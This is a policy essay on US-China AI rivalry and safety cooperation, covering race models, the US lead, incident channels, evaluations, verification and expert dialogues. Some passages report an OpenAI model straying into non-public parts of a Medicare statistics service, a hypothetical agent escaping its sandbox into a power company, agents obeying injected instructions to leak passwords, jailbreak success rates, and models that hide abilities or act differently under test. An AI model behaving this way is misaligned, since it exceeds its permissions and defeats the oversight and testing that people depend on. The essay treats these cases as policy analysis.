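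Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but they give a numerical example of why a government might choose one. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control of their own. They would then conclude that building it is less risky for the United States.

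Armstrong and colleagues' formula strengthens the case by formalizing the argument that chip controls allow more time for safety. In the formula, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a country far enough ahead can take every precaution without fear of being overtaken. Critics of a unilateral pause also doubt that China would stop. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

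But a large lead isn't always safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier dynamic model, a larger gap was more dangerous when enmity was high and safer when it was low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. So if tariffs and chip controls make China more hostile, they could undo some of the safety an American lead was supposed to provide.

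### The case that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and conclude that this makes racing extremely dangerous. If the technology could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack American data centres, perhaps with cyber weapons, before the United States finished building it. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. China is unlikely to be unaware of the project's progress, because huge data centres are hard to hide. And China would think it could still win only if the race were so close that there was no time for safety.

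The other two dangers arise even without a war. A system able to overwhelm every other military would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. An American victory could therefore destroy American democracy, which it was meant to protect.

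Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They give mutual restraint 10 points, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. Their numerical example also leaves out the option of an agreement. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%, and the United States kept to it, American leaders would face less risk than if they built one themselves.

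The 11% figure depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If a government rates that outcome at −20 instead of 0, holding back makes sense only if there is at least a 72% chance that its rival will do the same. Supporters of a race could reasonably choose a rating that low, since they fear permanent domination. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad, because it could end in war or loss of control.

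Their argument is convincing for a race to a single decisive weapon but much weaker for ordinary competition over better models and more customers. They acknowledge that if AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up and no country would gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, the more dangerous kind of race, and that American policy could provoke it to start, which would be an example of the security dilemma.

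### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead among publicly available models is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

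The lead also changes quickly. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one widely used index, three points behind the best public model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later the gap was 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), presumably because American companies had released newer models. The measured gap depends on the test, too. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

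None of these figures includes unreleased models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lead of three months is actually a lead of six, unless Chinese companies also hold models back. The figures also depend on how models are released, not just which country they come from. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

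Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. A country with a slightly weaker model and far more chips could still be ahead economically or militarily.

It is also unclear how much of China's progress depends on American models. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which could help a laboratory catch up with its rivals but probably not overtake them. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) counters that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The timing suggests that the model did not depend on distillation, but Moonshot, its developer, may have gathered some of the training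 data earlier.

Winning first and bargaining later works poorly as a strategy when the lead is only a few months. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold AI talks, and officials first met in September, so a three-month lead could have disappeared before the first session. With that lead, the United States could pause for only about three months to fix a dangerous model before China caught up. Brundage and Werner expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, because it has enough skilled engineers and chip controls can only delay its access to computing power.

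A small lead might grow quickly once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, as supporters of a race can argue. But that would also make the race more decisive, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found usually makes it more dangerous. A small gap makes joint limits more valuable to both countries but also harder to agree on, since Roussel and colleagues found the temptation to race strongest between near-equals.

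### Whether military AI can be kept out of the race

Bessent believes the two countries can compete and cooperate at the same time. In his November speech he said they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times. The agreement he reported after Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, is a difficult test of this view. Competition threatens such an agreement unless both sides can keep it without losing much speed or strength.

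Human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, comes close to meeting that condition. But Rendall and colleagues warn that automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system to automate a nuclear launch.

Keeping humans involved in all military uses of AI would require each side to give up much more. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may lose to one that does not, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person approved a strike. Each side would therefore worry that it was the only one waiting. Rendall and colleagues also expect that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Competition could therefore undermine the broad agreement Bessent described.

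Racing threatens the incident channel much less, because a government can warn its rival about an escaped software agent without slowing its own laboratories. The same is true of other technical work that gives a rival little advantage. Even a government determined to win has reason to take part, since an accident in the other country's laboratory could deprive it of the lead it is racing for.

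## Which technical safety problems can rivals work on together?

The United States and China can most easily work together on warning each other about AI accidents and agreeing on how to test AI models. Neither requires them to share their models. Cooperation gets harder the closer it comes to military secrets, or to anything that would help the country that is behind catch up.

### What makes a problem suitable

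A safety problem suits two rivals if it meets four conditions:

1. It endangers both of them. Terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries, whereas a Chinese model that repeats Communist Party propaganda worries only Washington.
2. Working on it does little to improve the rival's AI. A better way to shut down a runaway agent doesn't make the agent any more capable.
3. It exposes few secrets. Officials can report an accident without revealing how the model works. They would struggle to compare tests of AI attacks on power grids without discussing the weak points of real grids.
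4. It is worth doing even if the other side cheats. An American laboratory that learns a better way to contain an agent benefits even if the Chinese laboratory that suggested it ignores its own advice. A joint limit on training loses most of its value once one side breaks it.

The fourth condition matters most during a trade war because it keeps the possible loss small, so a deal needs little trust. When tariffs rise, it also matters how often politicians have to reapprove the work. A published test method stays available, but a shared laboratory needs visas, money and political permission every year.

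### What two studies found

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the second and third conditions in detail. It assesses whether each of four kinds of work would advance the most powerful AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage.

| Area | What it includes | A main risk | Judgement |
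|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or the computing power behind it | A partner plants a hidden flaw in the checking tool | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing clusters | A partner uses the shared computers for harmful work | More challenging |
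| Evaluation | Tests of what models can do and how they behave | Techniques for exposing dangerous abilities also improve the rival's model | More challenging |

Sharing a new evaluation technique may help a rival improve its models. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find out the most a model can do, but developers have also built this one into their products.

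Bucknall and colleagues still recommend some work in the two harder areas, such as testing for false or biased answers. But their ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and all 22 authors worked at Western institutions. They did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a harmless area could score well without being useful. They also rated *research* on verification, which rivals can do together much more easily than they can let each other's inspectors into a data centre.

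The other study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), looks for subjects on which the two countries already hold similar views. It uses 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including laws, technical standards and company papers. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each subject and discussed their disagreements.

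| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little transparency for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, models nobody can explain | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Information disclosure, risk assessments, liability, controls on inputs, pilot schemes |

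Agreement is strongest on bland subjects. When discussing dangerous capabilities, officials in the two countries could use the same words and mean different things. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. The concern in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order was how much an AI model would add to what an attacker could already find online. A model that refuses to name a poison but explains how to make it in innocent-sounding steps could pass a Chinese test and fail an American one.

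The American half of this comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Werbach observed later that year that the Trump administration had narrowed federal work on AI standards to cybersecurity and alignment (making models behave as intended). The two governments therefore probably agree less about bias than they did in 2024.

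Chinese policy has moved closer to American concerns about catastrophe. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, reposted on QOSHE, describes a Chinese safety framework from September 2025 that warns of AI-assisted weapons and of models replicating beyond human control. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had tested 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. If Siddiqui and colleagues repeated their study today, they might find strong overlap on dangerous capabilities.

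### Five problems compared

| Problem | What the two sides would exchange | What could leak | Could it survive a tariff rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Short notices of AI accidents that cross borders | What the sender's model can do and how the sender noticed | Probably, once both ends have staff |
| Evaluation methods | Test designs and standards for a valid result | Techniques that draw out dangerous abilities | Written methods could, but joint tests might not |
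| Verification tools | Open designs for checking claims | Details of chips and data-centre security | Research could, but inspections probably not |
| Protection of model weights | General security standards | Gaps in a laboratory's defences | Published standards could |
| Alignment research | Findings on containment, monitoring and deception | Training methods that also make models more useful | Published findings could, but joint projects might not |

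Evaluation methods are more suitable for cooperation than Bucknall and colleagues' rating suggests, as long as the two sides share how to run a test but keep their prompts private. Knight and Singer give the example of a laboratory study in which people with different levels of experience try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance, some with an AI model's help and some with only published papers. American and Chinese scientists could compare study designs, safety rules and harmless stand-ins without revealing the prompts that made a model most helpful. Each country could then use the better design on its own models, even if the other never ran the test.

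Biological risks are probably a better place to start than hacking. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be the most workable early subject, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. The two governments already hack each other, however. Under the June 2026 executive order, even the American threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified, so American officials could hardly discuss it with Chinese ones.

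Protecting model weights is only partly a shared problem. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Both governments would like to keep criminals from taking them, but each might also want to steal the other's, and sharing good security advice would make that harder. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers have less to protect. Cooperation can naturally go as far as published standards. Bucknall and colleagues point to international encryption standards, which countries developed together while keeping their own systems secret.

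Alignment research is the most valuable of the five and the hardest to separate from work that makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give better-rated ones. This makes the model less harmful but also much more useful. A government worried about losing its lead has good reason not to share the next such method with a rival.

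Some alignment problems carry less of this risk. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a Brookings event in October 2026, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested comparing ways to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also suggested comparing ways to build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that actually contain the models. Better sandboxes protect everyone and do little for a model's abilities. In the essay on QOSHE, Knight and Singer similarly would discuss filters and other safeguards outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

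US politics limit even voluntary standards. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Trump and Kratsios would probably accept a shared test method that each country may use or ignore, but they might not accept a jointly agreed pass mark.

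### One incident warning from start to finish

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The government of Australia, a US ally, did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). If a similar breach happened in China and Beijing was told as late, Chinese investigators could conclude on their own that the United States had attacked them.

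Suppose an AI agent escapes its sandbox during a test at an American company and reaches the computers of a power company in Guangdong. Neither government has published a procedure for this, so the steps below are one possible design.

1. **Detection.** The American company sees traffic leaving a sandbox that should have been sealed. The power company sees a strange login from an American address. The Americans know it is an accident but may not know where the agent went. The Chinese know where it is but have every reason to suspect hackers.
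2. **Telling the government.** The American company calls a duty officer in Washington. Its lawyers may want to wait, so the duty to call has to exist before the accident.
3. **The threshold.** Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, Stan reports. Nobody could judge that reliably in the first hour. A more practical rule would use facts the company can see: an agent is outside its operator's control, it has reached a computer in the other country, and the operator has not confirmed within an hour that it has stopped. The rule should still exclude trivial cases. If only two of 200 warnings a year mattered, the people receiving them would soon stop rushing to the phone.
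4. **The call.** The American duty officer contacts a Chinese duty office that is open all night and has a technical specialist and an interpreter available. The choice of office is awkward. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, understands the models but was not set up as an emergency service. The National Security Agency has the skills, but it also spies on China. Civilian cyber defence agencies on both sides may be the best compromise. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later.
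5. **Disclosure.** The Americans say when the agent escaped, which Chinese addresses it contacted, what it appears to be doing and how to block it. They also say that no government agency sent it. They leave out the model's design, the task it was working on and the exact flaw that let it out, which somebody else could exploit. Even so, they reveal that an American model can break out of a sandbox and into a power company.
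6. **Authentication.** A voice on the phone proves little now that AI can imitate one. Each office could instead sign its messages with a secret digital key, and the other could check the signature with a matching public key that the two had exchanged in person. A time and serial number would stop anyone from reusing an old message. The Chinese officer would then call back on a number agreed in advance. The equipment should be separate from ordinary networks, in case the agent has got into those too.
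7. **The response.** The Chinese office confirms receipt and passes the addresses to the power company, which checks them against its own records. If they match, it blocks the agent and keeps the evidence. It should never run software that the Americans send, because a false warning would be a good way to deliver an attack. The two offices stay in touch until both agree that the agent has stopped, and exchange a fuller account later.

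The public announcements of September and November 2026 settle very little of this, though officials may have agreed on more in private.

| Step | What the announcements settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing | Who has to watch for escaped agents |
| Telling the government | Nothing | Whether companies must report, and how quickly |
| Threshold | Bessent says the incident must be serious | What counts as an incident, and as serious |
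| Call | Both governments agree to have a direct channel, and Bessent expects it to be swift | Offices, staff, opening hours and starting date |
| Disclosure | Nothing | What a warning must contain and may leave out |
| Authentication | Nothing | Keys, equipment and call-back procedure |
| Response | Bessent says a human must be involved in any major military operation | Confirmation, follow-up and how long to hold off retaliation |

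The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen matters only if everything else fails and someone in Beijing considers a military response. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", but competition could still make a commander less patient with an American explanation.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an accident could be mistaken for an attack partly because there are no shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. A government could also launch a deliberate cyberattack, call it an accident and ask for patience. The channel cannot prevent this, but the power company should block the intruder either way, so a warning with correct addresses is useful even if the explanation is false. Beijing can decide later whether to believe it. Washington would gain from sending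 honest warnings even if Beijing never sent any, because they would make retaliation over an accident less likely.

According to China Daily, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public. The two governments could practice on the Medicare case, which would require almost nothing of them and would quickly show where they disagree about the threshold.

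Joint police work offers some evidence that such exchanges can survive tariffs. In September 2026 the two governments said they had recently solved several drug cases together and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The officers worked together while the United States was taxing most Chinese goods, and they presumably had to share names and evidence, which are at least as sensitive as a list of network addresses.

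### When test results become weapons

When a test shows that a model is dangerous, competitors can use the result to sell their own models. The clearest example is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the models.

CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read, such as orders to send a user's passwords to a stranger. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed these instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. CAISI also tried common jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. According to figures on QOSHE, R1-0528 gave harmful responses to these 94% of the time, and comparable American models did so 8% of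 the time.

The gap on jailbreaks is too large to dismiss, and anyone building a product on R1-0528 needed to know about it. The figure for agents is harder to interpret, because twelve times as often could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the danger to users would be very different. A downloaded model also lacks any filters its developer adds when offering it as a service. In its paper on R1 in *Nature* that month, DeepSeek reported that the model was much less safe without such filters and that open models are easier to jailbreak. The company and the American government therefore agreed about part of the problem.

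The report, which Lutnick used to warn against foreign AI, also compared price and performance and included a test for Chinese government propaganda. A Chinese engineer could accept all its safety figures and still conclude that the report's purpose was commercial.

China has made accusations too. For example, its vulnerability database claimed that Anthropic's Claude has a backdoor. When either government announces flaws in the other country's AI systems, the developers learn about them at the same time as hackers and customers.

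Asia Society writes that in June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. The pause gives politicians less to use against Chinese companies. But published evaluations also let foreign engineers see how American testers work, which is the kind of exchange MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to provide.

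The two governments could publish a test they both consider fair, then each run it on their own country's models and judge the results. If testers also examined foreign models, they could report any problems to the developer privately and allow, say, 90 days for a fix before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risks with each side when relations are bad. A British finding would be harder to dismiss as advertising for an American company, although Beijing might not regard a close American ally as neutral.

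None of this would stop a minister from quoting an embarrassing test result. Exchanges of test methods can probably survive commercial rivalry, but exchanges of results for models on sale are much more likely to break down. A rise in tariffs would increase that risk, because officials would be looking for reasons to discourage imports.

### How much can be verified today?

Some people think cooperation between rivals depends much more on verification than on trust. If Washington can check what Beijing does, it has less need to judge Beijing's motives. The argument is strong for agreements that limit what a country may build, because a government that kept its promise while the other cheated could lose a great deal. It is weaker for warnings and shared test methods, which the receiving country can check for itself or ignore.

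Current tools can verify some claims about AI much better than others:

| Claim | How well outsiders could check it today |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre contains a certain number of chips | Fairly well, if inspectors can enter |
| A company used no more than a certain amount of computing power for training | Poorly; Bucknall and colleagues call the methods "nascent" |
| A company trained a model on a particular set of data | In research, but not yet as a routine inspection |
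| A large language model will never behave dangerously | Not at all; mathematical proofs of safe behaviour don't yet work for such open-ended systems |
| Nobody has kept a secret copy of a model | Hardly at all, because copies are easy to make and hide |

Counting chips is the most promising problem because checking a small random sample can reveal whether any are missing. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5% of them. If inspectors pick 45 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. If only 1% are gone, inspectors need about 230 checks for the same chance. They don't have to examine the rest of the building or learn what the chips are doing.

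But random checks only cover chips on the list. A government that bought chips through smugglers, or made them in an undeclared factory, would pass every inspection.

Checking how companies use their chips requires much more access. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and its weaknesses, which would be valuable to a spy. Bucknall and colleagues discuss devices that could confirm a narrow claim without depending on the details of the chip. As with weapon locks, the inspected country would have to trust the device, and the inspecting country would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. Verification therefore replaces some of the need to trust the other government with a need to trust a device, which engineers from both countries can at least take apart.

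Either side might also hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool in order to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This would suit current relations, because researchers in both countries could keep looking for flaws during a tariff war, even if their governments had stopped meeting.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not the right framework at this stage, citing different views of the risks and a lack of data. China Daily reports that he preferred standards, principles and guidelines. His objection probably holds for binding limits on training, because outsiders can verify so little today.

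The two governments could still start work on verification before they want a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but did not bring it into force until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment. A similar experiment for AI could cost far less. Each country would train a small, harmless model at a declared data centre, and visiting engineers would try to work out how much computing power it had used. They would learn whether the method worked without seeing a sensitive model. A tariff dispute might delay the visits, but the engineers could publish the design beforehand and test it at home.

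## Do researchers and companies keep cooperating when governments do not?

American and Chinese AI experts kept meeting throughout the tariff war of 2025, while their governments held no known AI talks. They worked on shared definitions and drew up a common list of research priorities. AI companies joined some of these meetings, but they face legal and commercial barriers that matter less to professors and retired officials.

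### Meetings during the tariff war

The most durable series is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It began in October 2019, during the first trade war. The teams usually meet in neutral countries, and two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), though some accounts still give the total as twelve.

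| Date | Unofficial meeting | State of trade |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 February 2025 | Brookings-Tsinghua, round 12, Munich | First fentanyl tariff just imposed |
| 3 April 2025 | Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, online | Day after Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs |
| 26 April 2025 | AI safety scientists, Singapore | New US tariffs at 145%, Chinese at 125% |
| 22–25 July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai | Partial pause |
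| 15–16 November 2025 | Brookings-Tsinghua, round 13, Dubai | Truce about two weeks old |
| 11–12 February 2026 | Brookings-Tsinghua, round 14, Munich | Truce |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Second Singapore meeting | Truce, days after the Beijing summit |

The April meetings are good evidence that even extreme tariffs do not stop experts from talking. But the organisers had presumably planned them before the worst escalation, and keeping a planned meeting is easier than starting a new series. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025) describes the 3 April session as virtual, so participants did not have to travel.

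The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue slowed down. The teams had averaged a round about every six months until February 2025, but the next round came nine months later, just after the truce. Tariffs may have caused the delay, or the organisers may have had trouble finding a date. Some participants met in between, at a discussion of military AI in New York in September.

Xiao Qian, who has taken part in the dialogue since it began, said in January 2025 that political tension had limited its progress and that it became harder as "more sanctions" came out, according to the transcript in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). She did not mention tariffs.

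According to the same transcript, the teams coped with low trust partly by publishing nothing for the first few years. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail, so that neither could justify cutting corners by claiming the other didn't understand the dangers. In scenario exercises, they discussed accidents that could have happened to either country, and later played in mixed teams. They also compiled a glossary that lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side without trying to merge them. The glossary is useful preparation for an incident channel, because duty officers who define "loss of control" differently could misunderstand even an honest warning.

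### What the scientists agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao. They have met five times since October 2023, according to a student essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). In Beijing in March 2024, participants named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Later that year in Venice, they called AI safety a global public good. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI that deceives people.

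These statements give officials in both countries wording that respected scientists have already accepted. They are weaker evidence of what most AI researchers think, because people who join such meetings tend to already worry about extreme risks.

The Singapore meeting of April 2025 was broader, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The paper's list of contributors includes eight people from Tsinghua and others from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. It also includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other leading Chinese AI company. There are no US federal officials on the list either,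 though some may have attended without being listed.

The participants agreed on technical research priorities in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They left out policy. A committee of eight wrote the draft and revised it after comments, so the result reflects broad agreement rather than a vote. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the list does not commit anyone to funding the research or doing it jointly.

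Max Tegmark and colleagues compare safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information. Tegmark, one of the organisers, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit that February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The Singapore list is evidence that scientists agree on what they should study, but it offers little evidence of whether they agree on what companies may build, which is where the governments differ most.

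Chinese companies joined the second meeting, in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group added a fourth priority, preparing society for AI failures and misuse, and paid more attention to open-weight models. A companion report used information from AI developers to set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

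The truce may have made it easier for Chinese companies to attend. But AI agents and AI hacking had become much more pressing issues since 2025, which gave companies a reason to attend regardless of trade relations.

### Joint papers and parallel papers

The number of AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2023. Growth slowed to 2.1% in 2021, the lowest rate of the period. The number of joint papers therefore grew faster from 2018 to 2020, at the height of the first trade war, than in 2021, when tariffs had been stable for over a year.

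Papers often appear a year or more after the work begins, so the trade war might still have contributed to the slowdown. Other causes affected researchers more directly:

- **Visas.** In 2018 the United States shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, and in 2020 it barred many with links to China's military.
- **Investigations.** From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated suspected economic espionage and scientists' undisclosed ties to China. This made some researchers wary of Chinese partners even if they had nothing to hide.
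- **The pandemic.** China kept its borders largely closed from March 2020 until January 2023.

Yearly totals cannot separate these effects. They also stop before the 2022 chip controls and the 2025 tariffs, and they cover all AI research. There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety, so nobody can say with confidence whether the trade conflict has reduced joint safety research.

Chinese research on AI safety is growing. Thorbecke reports Concordia AI's finding that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced models, rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Two years earlier the average had been nearly 15 papers a month, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Chinese companies have been slower to publish safety results. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety evaluations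 alongside a model release in the year before Concordia AI's 2026 report.

But the number of Chinese papers can grow without any increase in cooperation. If teams in Shanghai and San Francisco, without any contact, each publish a test to detect models that hide their abilities, each can learn from the other's paper. This is valuable and needs no trust, but neither team has checked the other's results, heard about its failed attempts or agreed with it on what counts as passing. Parallel research could even increase because cooperation is failing, if scientists who can no longer work with foreign partners have to do everything themselves.

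### How an idea reached two presidents

Human control of nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a principle that unofficial experts agreed on before their presidents did. By April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle in Lima that November. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, later said the presidents had endorsed an area of agreement from the teams' dialogue.

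The order of events does not prove that the dialogue caused the statement. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that even before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, experts expected the two countries to agree on it because China had seemed receptive. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) reported that Matt Sheehan recommended it in early 2024 as an opening gesture because it was "not a huge sacrifice". Officials then had their own chance to discuss it in Geneva. The dialogue's most likely contribution was to show each government that well-connected people on the other side would accept the principle.

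Ideas usually spread through people, and some participants in these discussions have ties to government or the military. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke at the Munich round in February 2025 (Tsinghua CISS, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII*, 2025). American government representatives attended the New York discussion that September (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Attends High-Level Discussion in New York*, 2025). Three days after Trump left Beijing in May 2026, Tsinghua gathered experts from institutions including the Chinese military's National Defense University to discuss cooperation with the United States on AI risks (Tsinghua CISS, *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar*, 2026).

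R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and need outsiders to explore ideas. Governments can also deny any connection with an idea that turns out badly. That helps during a trade war, when a minister might not want to be seen offering the other side anything.

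These dialogues have only weak channels into the US government, though. China Focus argues that the Americans who join them and those who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups. For example, nobody has a formal duty to pass the glossary to the US standards agency. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence but leaves Americans unsure whether they are hearing an expert's opinion or an official position.

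### What companies can share

Companies know the most about how advanced models fail, but sharing that knowledge is also riskiest for them. In May 2024, Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable. Eight months later, the Biden administration put Zhipu on an export blacklist, alleging that the company had helped China's military.

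Americans can still talk to staff at a blacklisted company, but American law can treat sharing unpublished technical information as an export. An OpenAI engineer could discuss a published paper with Zhipu's staff but might need a licence to give them an unpublished test design. OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against sharing the design, and perhaps against discussing the paper. China also had new AI export controls by late October 2026, though Concordia AI, in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter, did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

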